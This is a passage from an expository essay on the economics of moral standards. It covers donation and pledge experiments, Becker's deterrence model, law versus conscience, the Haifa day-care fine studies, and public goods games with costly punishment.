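|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | €71.40 |
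| €100 | 2.8% | €88.17 |
| €200 | 2.3% | €102.40 |

The amount raised per letter did not differ significantly between the groups. Of every 1,000 people who received the €200 letter, about 5 gave €200 and 18 gave other amounts, averaging about €75. Without a suggestion, 31 would have given something, so the suggestion seems to have deterred about 8. If nearly all of the 18 gave less than €200, roughly 70 percent of the willing donors who did not reach the suggested amount still gave something. That is closer to the last column of the worked example than to the column in which they all give nothing.

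Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *Defaults and Donations*, found a similar balance in an experiment covering about 680,000 visits to the donation pages of Germany's largest donation website. They pre-filled the donation box with €10, €20 or €50, or left it at zero. The pre-filled amount became the most common gift. At €50, more visitors left without giving, but total giving stayed about the same because others gave more.

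A demanding request could also make people resent whoever makes it. Many charities avoid suggesting high amounts for this reason, but *When Should the Ask be a Nudge?*, which reports eight studies with 11,508 participants, found no sign that high preset amounts damaged donors' attitudes to the charity or to giving. This is only weak evidence about moral standards. Nobody tells a donor who ignores a preset €50 that she is a bad person, and people may react differently to a colleague who gives half his income and thinks they should too.

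### Telling people that they are obliged to give

Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022), in *Demanding the Morally Demanding*, came closer to testing a moral demand. They paid online participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to GiveDirectly, a charity that helps people in poor countries. Some participants first read an argument about global poverty. Others read the same argument with an added statement that they were "morally obligated" to give. A control group read about parliamentary procedure.

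In two experiments with about 3,700 participants, the argument raised the share who donated by 11 and 12 percentage points, and the amount donated by 52 and 43 percent, respectively. Adding the sentence about obligation had no detectable effect on how many people gave. The first experiment found weak evidence that donors gave less after reading it, but the second did not.

The result counts against the idea that people stop giving when told that giving is a duty. Sachs (2019), in *Demanding the demanding*, had reviewed the earlier evidence and concluded that nobody should be confident that stating demanding requirements is counterproductive. But Grodeck and Schoenegger's sentence did not say how much the participants had to give. Someone who donated 10 pence could think she had done her duty, so the experiment did not show what people do after failing to meet a standard.

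Grodeck and Schoenegger also described a pledge to give 1 percent of one's income to some participants and a 10 percent pledge to others. On a five-point scale, participants rated their likelihood of ever taking the 1 percent pledge at 2.47 on average, against 2.0 for the 10 percent pledge. In the 1 percent group, 34 of 601 people clicked a link to learn more, compared with 21 of 593 in the 10 percent group. If the same share of those who clicked in each group went on to pledge and kept to it, the 10 percent pledge would still raise about six times as much. However, clicking a link commits nobody to anything, and the gap in uptake between the two pledges could widen when people have to pay.

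Alexander's difficulty was that his obligation had no limit. One small experiment tested whether people give more when there is a limit. In *Do Donation Ceilings Increase Contributions?*, Cochard, Peterlé and Tisserand (2025) told some of their 210 laboratory participants that there was a maximum they could donate. Compared with a neutral request, the ceiling made people more likely to give and raised the amount they gave. It did at least as well as suggesting an amount. Perhaps people give more readily when they know the most they can be asked for, though a ceiling may also work by bringing a particular figure to mind.

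### The 10 percent pledge

Giving What We Can, which promotes charitable giving, asks people to pledge to give at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities for life. Its records cover giving under the kind of standard Alexander had in mind, over years and in substantial sums, but they have no comparison group, and the members chose the standard themselves.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 percent of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year. The share then fell quickly and levelled off near 28 percent. Among people who had pledged recently and still recorded donations, average giving held steady at about $8,500 a year.

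Pledgers do not have to record their gifts, so some of those with no recorded donations may be giving too. When Whitfield's team surveyed people with no recorded donations for 2023, only 20 of the 48 who answered confirmed that they had given nothing. The team then followed up with people who had ignored the survey, and all six who gave a figure said they had donated nothing to highly effective charities that year. Combining these answers, Whitfield estimated that only about 40 percent of active pledgers had donated to such charities in 2023. The estimate depends on very few replies, and Giving What We Can has said that it has no reliable figure for how many people fulfil the pledge.

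Many people evidently fail to keep up even a standard they chose. If most of them had cut their giving from 10 percent to, say, 6, the average recorded gift should have fallen. It did not, which suggests that people tend to stop giving altogether, as in the version of the worked example where a high standard does harm. But someone who now gives 6 percent may be embarrassed to record it, and would then look in the records like someone who gives nothing. Most of those who answered the follow-up survey said they intended to give in future or had lacked income that year. Neither answer shows that a lower standard would have kept them giving.

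The pledge also seems to produce less extra giving than Alexander's story might suggest. Whitfield estimated from surveys of donors that only about a third of pledged donations happened because of Giving What We Can. People find it hard to say what they would have done otherwise, but many pledgers were probably generous already.

According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had thought, while those who stay give more over time. People who move up from a Trial Pledge to the 10 percent pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average pledger. The easier start may build a habit. Or it may be that only people who find giving easy move up, in which case starting everyone on a trial would achieve much less.

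### Standards fitted to the person

Alexander tried for a long time to be a vegetarian, but most vegetables make him gag, and he kept going back to a diet of mostly meat. He then adopted a looser rule that allows no meat except fish at home and any meat except chicken in restaurants. He has mostly kept to it for a year and eats much less meat than before. He feels proud when he keeps the rule and guilty when he breaks it. He thinks that if others told him the rule was too weak to count, he would stop trying, which would be worse for him and for the animals.

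Alexander is practising what economists call price discrimination, charging each buyer as much as that buyer is willing to pay. It would be hard for a society to set a different standard for each person, because people cannot see how much willpower others have, but a person can set one for herself. In the worked example, fitting the standard to each person doubled average giving, assuming people judged their limits correctly. If everyone set her own standard at half of what she could bear, average giving would be 5 percent, the same as under a single standard of 10 percent. Someone who never feels tempted to break her rule has probably set it too low. Alexander argues with himself at the supermarket and occasionally gives in, which is some evidence that his rule is near his limit.

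Others can tailor a request without knowing a person's exact limit. Savchuk (2024), in *New Research Could Help Nonprofits Attract Millions of Online Donors*, describes an experiment with more than 400,000 users of PayPal, whose charity page offered buttons for $25, $50, $75 and $100. Replacing the $75 button with one for $10 brought in more donors, and replacing it with one for $200 raised more money. Showing different buttons to different users improved both results, but did not entirely remove the trade-off between them. A moral code could similarly ask the rich for a larger share of their income, but people would probably object if it asked more of those with stronger wills.

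### Being better than average

Alexander also considers the easier standard of being morally better than the average person. It requires little of anyone at first, but as people meet it, the average rises and the standard rises with it. He suggests that this could stop only at universal sainthood. He thinks something like it may have happened with racism, since earlier opponents of racism were very racist by present standards but defeated people who were worse.

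The rise can stop much sooner if people's willingness to give stays the same. In the worked example, suppose everyone aims to give 2 percentage points more than last year's average. If those who cannot manage that give nothing, the average rises from 3 percent to about 4.3 percent and stays there. If they give what they can, it settles at about 6.9 percent. As the target rises, more people fall short of it, and eventually they hold the average down as much as the others push it up. To reach sainthood, people would have to become willing to give more as those around them gave more.

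There is some evidence that they do, at least slightly. Edwards and List cite experiments by Shang and Croson, who told callers donating to a radio station how much another donor had given. Mentioning an unusually large gift raised average donations by about 12 percent, while mentioning a small one lowered them. But these callers had already decided to donate, and the experiments concerned single gifts, not a standard that kept rising for generations.

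People also fail the standard for no good reason when almost everyone behaves well. Alexander points out that Americans generally don't kill their brothers, and that the half who are least opposed to it need not feel bad. He also likes the idea of always having as many good people as bad, since the bad would then be less able to take over and redefine goodness. But the two groups are equal only if "average" means the median, the person in the middle. If nine people give 1 percent of their income and a tenth person gives 51 percent, the mean is 6 percent, and nine of the ten fall below it.

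### Causes that need a lot from a few people

A friend of Alexander's objected that total effort may be the wrong thing to maximise. It matters more whether a billionaire gives away a large share of a fortune than whether most people do, and a gifted scientist who spends a career on a disease may achieve more than thousands of people who each help for an hour. Suppose, in the worked example, that contributions below 15 percent of income did no good. A standard of 10 percent would achieve nothing, and the best standard would be 15 percent, even though three quarters of people would fail to meet it and give up.

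Alexander's first reply is that the same reasoning applies within the group of exceptional people. A standard that gets the most from people in general should also get the most from billionaires, if it asks for a share of income rather than a fixed sum. He accepts that this may fail in two cases. In the first, the public would otherwise press exceptional people to do far more, and a low general standard gives those people an excuse not to. The second is work such as cancer research, which requires years of training before it produces anything, so many small efforts cannot replace a large one.

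A society can partly avoid the problem by setting more than one standard. It can blame people only for falling below a modest standard and keep special admiration for those who go far beyond it, which fits Kaplow and Shavell's argument for attaching virtue to rare sacrifice. This works less well if people stop once they meet the modest standard, as some of the graduates who were asked for $20 seem to have done.

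### Whether a low bar misstates what people owe

Someone who agrees with Singer that affluent people should give far more than custom requires may object that a 10 percent standard is false, however useful it is, because people who meet it have not done enough. Alexander answers that there is no truth about how much a person must do to count as good apart from what works. Even if morality is objective and his rule about meat violates it, he does not see who would benefit from hearing so.

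A society could keep the low bar by teaching that nobody should blame people for stopping at 10 percent, without teaching that they owe no more. But the reward might motivate people less if they understood the difference. Alexander might not have felt proud of giving 10 percent if the group he joined had told him he still owed most of the rest.

Grodeck and Schoenegger found that telling people about an obligation did not noticeably reduce giving, which offers some hope that candour does little harm. But none of these experiments tested a message that asked for a modest amount while admitting that people owed more. A low standard may also be hard to raise later, because children who grow up hearing that good people give a tenth may come to think that no one could reasonably ask for more.

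## What law can enforce and what morality can enforce

In the bonfire town, a tax of 6 on each fire did better than any amount of guilt. But the example assumed that officials saw every fire and collected the tax at no cost. In practice, enforcing a law takes police and courts, and many offenders go unpunished. Guilt and blame therefore have an advantage over law for some kinds of conduct.

### The economics of deterrence

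Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the standard economic model of enforcement. He assumed that people decide whether to commit an offence as they decide anything else, by comparing what they expect to get from it with what they could get by spending their time in other ways. The expected utility of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the utility of each outcome. Someone who is indifferent to risk, and who gives up nothing else by offending, will offend if Y > pf. In an example from Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine amounts to an expected penalty of $100. That would stop someone who stood to gain $80, but not someone who stood to gain $150.

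The expected fine, pf, has the same role here as guilt in Kaplow and Shavell's model. A person who faces both will offend only if her gain exceeds the expected fine plus the guilt. Unlike the fine, guilt does not depend on whether she is caught.

In Becker's model, the authorities choose p and f to make society's total loss as small as possible:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences. D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, C is the cost of police and courts, and the last term is the cost of the punishments. For fines, b is about zero, because someone else receives what the offender pays. For prison, b is more than 1, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards. The authorities could prevent almost every offence by raising p and f, but beyond some point the extra enforcement costs more than the harm it prevents.

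Suppose that catching one fire in ten costs the bonfire town 0.1 per resident, and catching every fire costs 1. If the town catches every fire and fines residents 6 for each, welfare falls from the 0.8 of the original example to −0.2. If it catches one in ten and fines them 60, residents who are indifferent to risk will light the same fires, and welfare is 0.7. The best level of guilt gave welfare of 0, before subtracting the cost of teaching it. So the town should prefer the rare, large fine to guilt, but it might prefer guilt to catching every fire.

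This reasoning seems to favour catching very few offenders and punishing them ruinously. But a resident may not have 60 to pay, and Becker mentions that juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is severe. He also cites early American estimates for seven major felonies, in which the likelihood of conviction generally affected crime more than the severity of punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks, so a tiny chance of a huge penalty deters them less than a smaller, more likely penalty with the same average.

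Stigler adds that heavy penalties for small offences can encourage large ones. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. The solution, which economists call marginal deterrence, is to punish worse offences more heavily so that offenders have a reason to stop at the lesser one. Suppose a thief can steal $100 or $1,000, with a one-in-ten chance of conviction either way. The larger theft brings in $900 more, so the fine for it has to be at least $9,000 higher to deter him from choosing it. Convicting innocent people also weakens deterrence. If guilty people have a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine and innocent people a one-in-twenty chance, the offence adds only $50 to a person's expected penalty.

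Moral teaching needs marginal deterrence too. *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (Posner and Rasmusen, 1999) argues that rational parents will not try to make a child feel as guilty about unbrushed teeth as about shoplifting.

### Sanctions without the state

Posner and Rasmusen define a norm as a social rule that does not depend on government to announce or enforce it. Moral rules, table manners and the rules of grammar are all norms by this definition. Several sanctions may support the same norm. In one of their examples, a drunk driver hits a bus and kills a child. He has wrecked his own car, which is an automatic sanction. He feels guilt, and he feels shame because his neighbours look down on him. His employer learns that he is an alcoholic, which is an informational sanction. The child's parents condemn him, and the whole community ostracises him.

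These sanctions differ in whether they benefit the people who impose them. An employer who avoids an unreliable worker protects himself, so he needs no further reason to do it. Neighbours who stop inviting a man to dinner may lose his company and gain nothing, so each might prefer to leave the snubbing to the others.

Posner and Rasmusen use a game to explain why parents take the trouble to instil guilt. A job is worth 40 to their daughter, and if she is hired she could steal another 30 without being detected. The employer gains 10 from an honest worker and loses 20 on a thief. If the daughter's guilt from stealing would be less than 30, she would steal, and the employer, expecting this, does not hire her. If it would be more than 30, she would be honest, and she gets the job. Her conscience makes her better off by 40, and she never feels the guilt because she never steals. A fine could not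 deter her, because nobody would detect the theft.

The result depends on the employer being able to judge her character, perhaps from her school record and references. If he can't, parents who care only about her income have little reason to give her a conscience. Posner and Rasmusen suggest that parents may prefer to instil shame, because a child does best by breaking rules without getting caught, and she feels shame mostly when she is caught.

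Norms are hard to create because they are public goods. Everyone benefits from a good norm, including people who did nothing to establish it. The same problem discourages people from removing a bad one, so a society may have many norms even if new ones rarely appear. Norms that rest on guilt and shame are especially hard to change because they depend on upbringing.

### Dividing the work between law and morality

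Shavell (2001), in *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, compared the social costs of law and morality, the size and likelihood of their sanctions, and the information each requires. The rough comparison below treats conscience and public opinion separately.

| | Law | Conscience | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a rule | Fairly quick, once legislators agree | Slow, since adults must teach every child | Slow, since many people must come to share the rule |
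| Fit to particular cases | Detailed, but limited to what a court can establish | Simple, but can depend on facts only the person knows | Simple, and depends on what others hear |
| Likelihood of a sanction | Depends on detection and proof | Almost certain for those who have internalised the rule | Depends on news getting around |
| Size of a sanction | Can be very large | Limited by how much guilt people can feel | Usually mild, but severe in a group that is hard to leave |
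| Effect on people with weak consciences | Still deters them | Little or none | Deters those who value their reputation |

Law fits individual cases better than morality in some ways and worse in others. A tax code can run to thousands of pages because specialists read it, whereas a moral rule has to be simple enough for a child to learn. But a court can apply only distinctions that somebody can prove. A person usually knows whether she forgot a promise or just didn't feel like keeping it, and can feel guilty only in the second case.

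Morality alone works best where each breach does little harm and a court would struggle to establish the facts. If a man repeats a secret a friend told him, the expense of a trial would far outweigh the harm, and the evidence would be one person's word against another's. But the man knows what he did, and the friend can stop confiding in him. Some people will betray secrets anyway, but the harm is too small to justify policing them.

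Law alone suits rules that are too technical, or change too often, to teach as matters of conscience, such as the minimum thickness of insulation on electrical wiring. Most people have no feelings about insulation, and parents could not sensibly instil any. An inspector can measure the wire, and the legislature can amend the figure when materials improve. People may still feel a general duty to obey the law, but the rule does not depend on feelings about insulation.

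Preventing theft takes both law and morality, because the gains can be large, the harm is serious, and some people feel no guilt about it. Posner and Rasmusen report the common view that norms do more than laws to prevent theft, but they doubt the norms would last long without the laws. They also point out that some people who don't care about guilt or shame and have no reputation to lose still fear prison.

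Conscience also makes the law easier to enforce. Suppose that 1,000 people are tempted by a theft worth $100, and that the police can solve only ten cases. If everyone steals, each thief has a 1 percent chance of conviction, and the fine would have to exceed $10,000 to deter them. If conscience restrains 900 of them, each of the remaining 100 has a 10 percent chance of conviction if they all steal, and any fine over $1,000 is enough. This calculation assumes that the fine does not change how strongly conscience restrains the other 900.

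### When a fine weakens a moral motive

Suppose a father who collects his child late from day care, keeping a teacher waiting, would feel guilt equivalent to a fine of 15 shekels. The centre then introduces a fine of 10. If his guilt stays the same, the total penalty for being late rises to 25. But if he thinks that paying settles the matter, and his guilt falls to 3, the total penalty falls to 13, and he will be late more often than before.

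A field study in Haifa, Israel, is the best-known evidence that something like this can happen. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late collections at ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and their contracts specified no consequence for late collection. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Monthly fees were 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week.

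| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late collections doubled where the fine applied and did not fall when it ended. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, Bowles takes this to mean that the fine put a price on lateness and undermined parents' sense of obligation to the teachers, though he allows that other interpretations are possible. Gneezy and Rustichini offered an explanation that does not involve morality. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared that the centre would expel their child. After the notice announcing the fine went up, they had reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. This would also explain why lateness rose gradually, as parents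 tested how much the centre would tolerate, and why it stayed high after the fine ended. The moral explanation also requires assuming that parents still treated lateness as something they could buy, even when it was free. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the study with ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness again rose after a 10-shekel fine was introduced and again failed to fall when the fine ended. This time there were also records for each family, and the families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. That fits the information explanation slightly better, since those families had the most reason to worry about an unstated limit, but they may also have been the ones who valued extra time the most.

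Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, got a different result when they described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and did not change their social or moral concerns about it in the way the moral explanation predicts. This is weaker evidence about behaviour than the two field studies, because people imagining a fine may not predict well what they would do after weeks of paying one, but it does count against treating the moral explanation as established.

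Experiments beyond Haifa also show that incentives can weaken moral motives, which economists call crowding out, or strengthen them, which they call crowding in. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and found both effects, but crowding out was more common. People may infer from an incentive that whoever introduced it distrusts them, or that self-interest is appropriate in the situation. They may also feel that the incentive takes away their autonomy, and over time it may change which motives they learn. In one experiment, children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but after they received a toy as a reward, their rate of helping fell by 40 percent. These children had not learned that a penalty was milder than they feared, so the information explanation for Haifa does not apply to them.

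An incentive can crowd out moral motives and still work. Bowles describes an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala in which 192 German students could contribute to a shared fund. With no bonus, purely selfish students would have contributed 25 units each, and the real students contributed 37. With a large bonus for the top contributor, selfish students would have contributed 50, and the real students contributed 53. The bonus raised contributions by 16 units, but the amount beyond what self-interest would explain fell from 12 to 3, a loss that total contributions alone would not show.

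Experiments with Colombian villagers show how hard it is to predict the effect of a fine. Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues gave them a game about sharing a forest, in which each player gained by taking more but all did best if everyone took little. In a study published in 2000, the villagers at first took 44 percent less than the amount that would have maximised their own earnings. Some groups then faced a small fine for taking too much. They cut back at first, but by the end they took nearly as much as purely selfish players would have taken under the fine. In a similar study by Cárdenas in 2004, villagers went from taking 44 percent less than the selfish level to taking 55 percent less when a small fine was introduced, and a larger fine had almost no further effect. Cárdenas thought that the fine had reminded people of their common interest in the forest. Bowles concludes that the message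 people take from a fine matters as well as its size.

Pay can also leave moral or personal motives intact. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) describes the theory that rewards that seem controlling weaken people's own motivation, while those that seem supportive strengthen it. It also cites a 2006 study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of programmers working on Apache, a free software project.

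A large enough penalty can usually make up for lost guilt when officials can observe the conduct. Gneezy and Rustichini note that many American day-care centres charge large late fees that rise with the delay, and seem to have few late parents. Guilt is harder to replace when officials can observe only part of what matters. In 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, and docked pay beyond that. The next year, firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles thinks a heavier penalty would have brought them back to work, but doubts that it could have secured their bravery or professionalism.

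Law can weaken morality in other ways. Posner and Rasmusen observe that if the penalty for slander is too high, people will be afraid to gossip, and gossip is how neighbours learn whom to blame. Morality can also weaken law. A legal penalty for duelling, for example, may make a duel better proof of a man's honour.

### Where moral codes differ from law

The comparison with law helps explain how sanctions affect behaviour, but it is much less useful for deciding how to introduce a moral rule. A legislature can reduce a fine that it finds too high, but no vote can reduce the guilt people attach to an act. A woman who decides that her parents were wrong to condemn an act may go on feeling guilty about it for years. Reformers who calculate the best level of guilt can therefore aim for it, but they have no direct way to set it.

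Laws can also start on a particular day. The Haifa notice said the fine would apply from the following Sunday, but no notice could have made parents feel guilty from that day. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight. Posner and Rasmusen use this as an example of a change that needed government, because drivers could not safely switch one at a time. A moral rule usually spreads gradually, so for a long time some people feel bound by it and others do not. Gradual change can be an advantage. Posner and Rasmusen argue that if people had suddenly given up private vengeance before police and courts were well developed, anarchy would have followed.

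Nobody sets the total penalty for breaking a moral rule, either. A judge can impose a fine of 60 and stop there. But if fifty neighbours each decide to snub a man for lighting a bonfire, he may suffer far more than any of them thinks he deserves, and if each assumes the others will do it, he may suffer nothing. A government can also tax everyone to pay for police, but people who enforce a moral rule have to bear the burden themselves.

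## Why people punish breaches of a moral rule

Neighbours who snub a man for lighting bonfires bear the burden of punishing him themselves, but the whole street gets the cleaner air. Harwick (2020) argues in *Inside and Outside Perspectives on Institutions* that, for this reason, no large group of purely self-interested people could maintain a rule that requires sacrifices for the common good.

### A game with 100 players

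Harwick uses the public goods game, a standard model of situations in which everyone gains if all contribute but each person gains by holding back. Each of N players starts with 1 unit and puts some amount of it, c, into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by γ and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. A player ends up with

payoff = 1 − c + γ × (total contributions) / N

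Suppose there are 100 players and the multiplier is 3. A player who contributes her unit gets 0.03 back, so she loses 0.97 whatever the others do, while the other 99 gain 2.97 between them. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 3 units, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a player who holds back while the other 99 contribute ends up with 3.97. The temptation to hold back exists whenever the multiplier is smaller than the number of players. Paying taxes honestly and keeping a river clean have roughly this structure.

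### Why repetition helps pairs more than crowds

Two people who deal with each other regularly can often manage without a moral rule. If one cheats, the other can refuse to cooperate next time, and the prospect of losing future gains keeps both honest. In a large group, refusing to cooperate also harms people who did nothing wrong. A player who stops contributing in protest lowers the payoff of every other player by 0.03, innocent players as well as the offender.

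Mistakes make this worse. Suppose everyone contributes until somebody fails to, and then stops for good. If each contribution has a 1 percent chance of failing by mistake, a pair can expect its first mistake after about 50 rounds, but a group of 100 can expect one in the first round or two. So the group needs a more forgiving policy, such as continuing unless more than ten people failed to contribute in the previous round. A player who deliberately holds back then ends the cooperation only if exactly ten others also failed, which at this rate of mistakes happens less than once in ten million rounds. Every player can therefore hold back with little risk, and once enough of them do, the cooperation ends.

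Harwick cites simulations by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in which contributions fell steeply once groups had more than about five members. He accepts that some institutions avoid the problem by turning dealings among many people into dealings between two. For example, a customer who gets bad bread can go to another baker. But markets depend on people respecting property, and enforcing property rights is itself a public good.

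### Who pays for punishment

Now suppose players can penalise a particular offender, paying 1 unit for each unit they take from her. She will contribute if she expects a penalty of more than 0.97 for not contributing. A player who imposes this penalty by himself pays slightly more than 0.97 and gets 0.03 from each contribution she makes afterwards. He needs 33 rounds to recover his money, and he would do better if somebody else punished her.

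The cost of punishing one player is small if the other 99 share it. Each pays 0.01, and together they impose a penalty of 0.99, which is enough to make her contribute. Each then gets back three times what he paid. But each of the 99 has a reason to drop out, because he would save his 0.01, the other 98 would still impose a penalty of 0.98, and she would still contribute.

Punishing a rule-breaker benefits everyone, but the burden falls on the punisher, so each person would rather leave it to others. This is the second-order free-rider problem. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, people who contribute but never punish can exploit those who do both. The group could also penalise people who fail to punish, but somebody would have to take on that burden too.

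Putting someone in charge doesn't remove the difficulty. Harwick cites a 1982 proof by the economist Bengt Holmström that when a team divides all its output among its members and their effort is hard to observe, no way of dividing it can keep every member from shirking. An owner could motivate them by keeping the output whenever it falls short, but then the owner would gain from a shortfall.

Self-interest can explain more punishment if punishers organise. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people often gang up on free riders when this is worthwhile, whereas earlier models had punishers acting separately. Ten players who share the burden of punishing lose just under 0.1 each, and they recover this from four rounds of the offender's contributions. If each of the ten acts only when the other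 nine do, the offender goes unpunished if any of them drops out. This makes the problem much smaller, but each player would still prefer to be one of the 89 who lose nothing.

### The inside and outside perspectives

Harwick concludes that cooperation in large groups requires at least some people whose preferences or beliefs depart from their material payoffs. In the example, a player who would feel guilt worth more than 0.97 contributes even if nobody is watching. She joins 98 others in punishing someone else if her indignation is worth more than 0.01. Harwick says that no society is incentive-compatible, but he counts only material payoffs. A moral rule can still be incentive-compatible if guilt and indignation are counted too.

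Not everyone needs these feelings, because if enough people are willing to punish, selfish people will also find it best to contribute, and the punishers will rarely have to act. Harwick thinks a religion can serve several kinds of people at once, offering theology to those already inclined to cooperate and threatening the rest with the wrath of God.

His main example of a useful false belief is trial by ordeal, which he takes from the economist Peter Leeson. In medieval Europe, a court that could not tell whether an accused man was guilty might ask him to plunge his hand into boiling water, on the understanding that God would protect him if he was innocent. Leeson argued that this worked surprisingly well, because innocent believers agreed to the ordeal while guilty ones expected burns and refused. The priests could therefore infer that a man who agreed was probably innocent, and they seem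 to have made the test milder for such people, consciously or not. A large proportion of those who went through with an ordeal passed.

Harwick calls the believers' account of ordeals, that God reveals the guilty, the inside perspective. The outside perspective is the economist's explanation of what ordeals achieve and why they last. He thinks the two are irreconcilable, because an ordeal stops working once the accused adopt the outside perspective. Suppose half of the accused are guilty. If all the accused believe, only the innocent agree to the ordeal. If a fifth of the guilty stop believing and agree to it, one in six of those who agree is guilty. If nobody believes, everyone agrees, and the priests learn nothing. Courts apparently understood this, since Leeson found that they did not use ordeals on known non-believers.

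Moral feelings may survive explanation better than factual beliefs do, since people can go on feeling guilty about an act after they stop thinking it wrong. Harwick accepts that people could do without false beliefs if they valued cooperation strongly enough for its own sake and were also willing to punish. He doubts that many societies could rely on this alone, because even people who start out cooperative tend to stop when they see others taking advantage. He also cites evidence that people sometimes adopt beliefs in order to support an institution, which would make those beliefs harder to dislodge. Whether it is right to hide the real reasons for a rule is a separate question.

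Harwick's theory also has to explain how people whose feelings put them at a disadvantage survive alongside selfish people. He answers that groups with many cooperators outcompete groups with few. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of this idea, finds it a plausible explanation for large joint ventures such as warfare and managing irrigation. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue instead that a modest amount of punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without competition between groups. Someone designing a moral code doesn't need to settle this dispute if people already have the feelings.

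### Conventions or internalised rules

The political theorist Russell Hardin gave moral feeling a smaller role. He thought cooperative order rests mainly on conventions, which people follow largely out of self-interest. In the simplest case, drivers keep to the same side of the road as everyone else to avoid collisions, which requires no moral feeling. Hardin was suspicious of theories that add a sense of justice to make cooperation work on a large scale, and called Rawls's version of this step "magical".

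The philosopher Gerald Gaus replied that internalised moral rules are fundamental even in very small groups, where self-interest should be most effective. People who return every injury can get trapped in cycles of retaliation, so even a band of hunters needs shared ideas about which injuries justify a response. Gaus cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found records of capital punishment in about half of the hunter-gatherer societies in his database. He also cites the simulations by Bowles and Gintis, in which groups of more than 10 seldom developed cooperation through reciprocity, and groups of more than 15 almost never did, even when mistakes were rare.

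Gaus thinks a moral rule can be useful even where self-interest already favours cooperation. Suppose hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any of them could leave to catch a hare. Each does best to stay if he expects the others to, but if one man left, the rest could begin to doubt one another. A rule that makes leaving wrong gives them another reason to stay.

Hardin convincingly explains conventions like the rule of the road, where a person who breaks the rule alone suffers for it at once. Harwick sets such cases aside because this immediate harm makes a special explanation unnecessary. But in the game with 100 players, someone who breaks the rule alone gains 0.97. A convention based on self-interest can last there only if other people punish those who break it, and Hardin would still have to explain why they punish.

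### Experiments on costly punishment

People punish at their own expense, at least in laboratories. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every group member received 0.4 tokens for each token anyone in the group contributed, so each player earned most by contributing nothing. In one condition, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. Cutting someone's earnings by a tenth cost 1 token, and cutting them to zero cost 30.

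Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the tokens. When the same four people played together throughout, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything in the last round. The further a player's contribution fell short, the more heavily the others punished that player. Free riding made the cooperators angry.

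Fehr and Gächter also tested whether people punished only to get better behaviour from their own group later. They reshuffled some of the groups after every round, so that a punisher was very unlikely to meet the same three people again. Players still punished, although a purely selfish player would have left it to whoever met the offender next. Harwick thinks cooperation requires this kind of willingness to punish without personal gain. Because every group had four members, the experiments can't confirm that contributions collapse in larger groups, though Harwick also cites them for that.

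*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token a player spent on punishment took 3 tokens from another player. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
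| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The opportunity to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. The main reason seems to be that some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Boston had the least antisocial punishment, while in some cities players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed (rank correlation −0.90).

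Revenge probably explains much of this. Players did not know who had punished them but could guess that it was the high contributors, and they punished cooperators more after being punished themselves. Some may also have resented people who made them look stingy. Antisocial punishment was less severe in countries where the rule of law was stronger and where people more firmly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This suggests that blame works best where people already agree about what deserves it, though a comparison of 16 groups of students cannot show which comes first. Otto (2026) writes that cultural background mainly explains the differences between countries in experiments of this kind.

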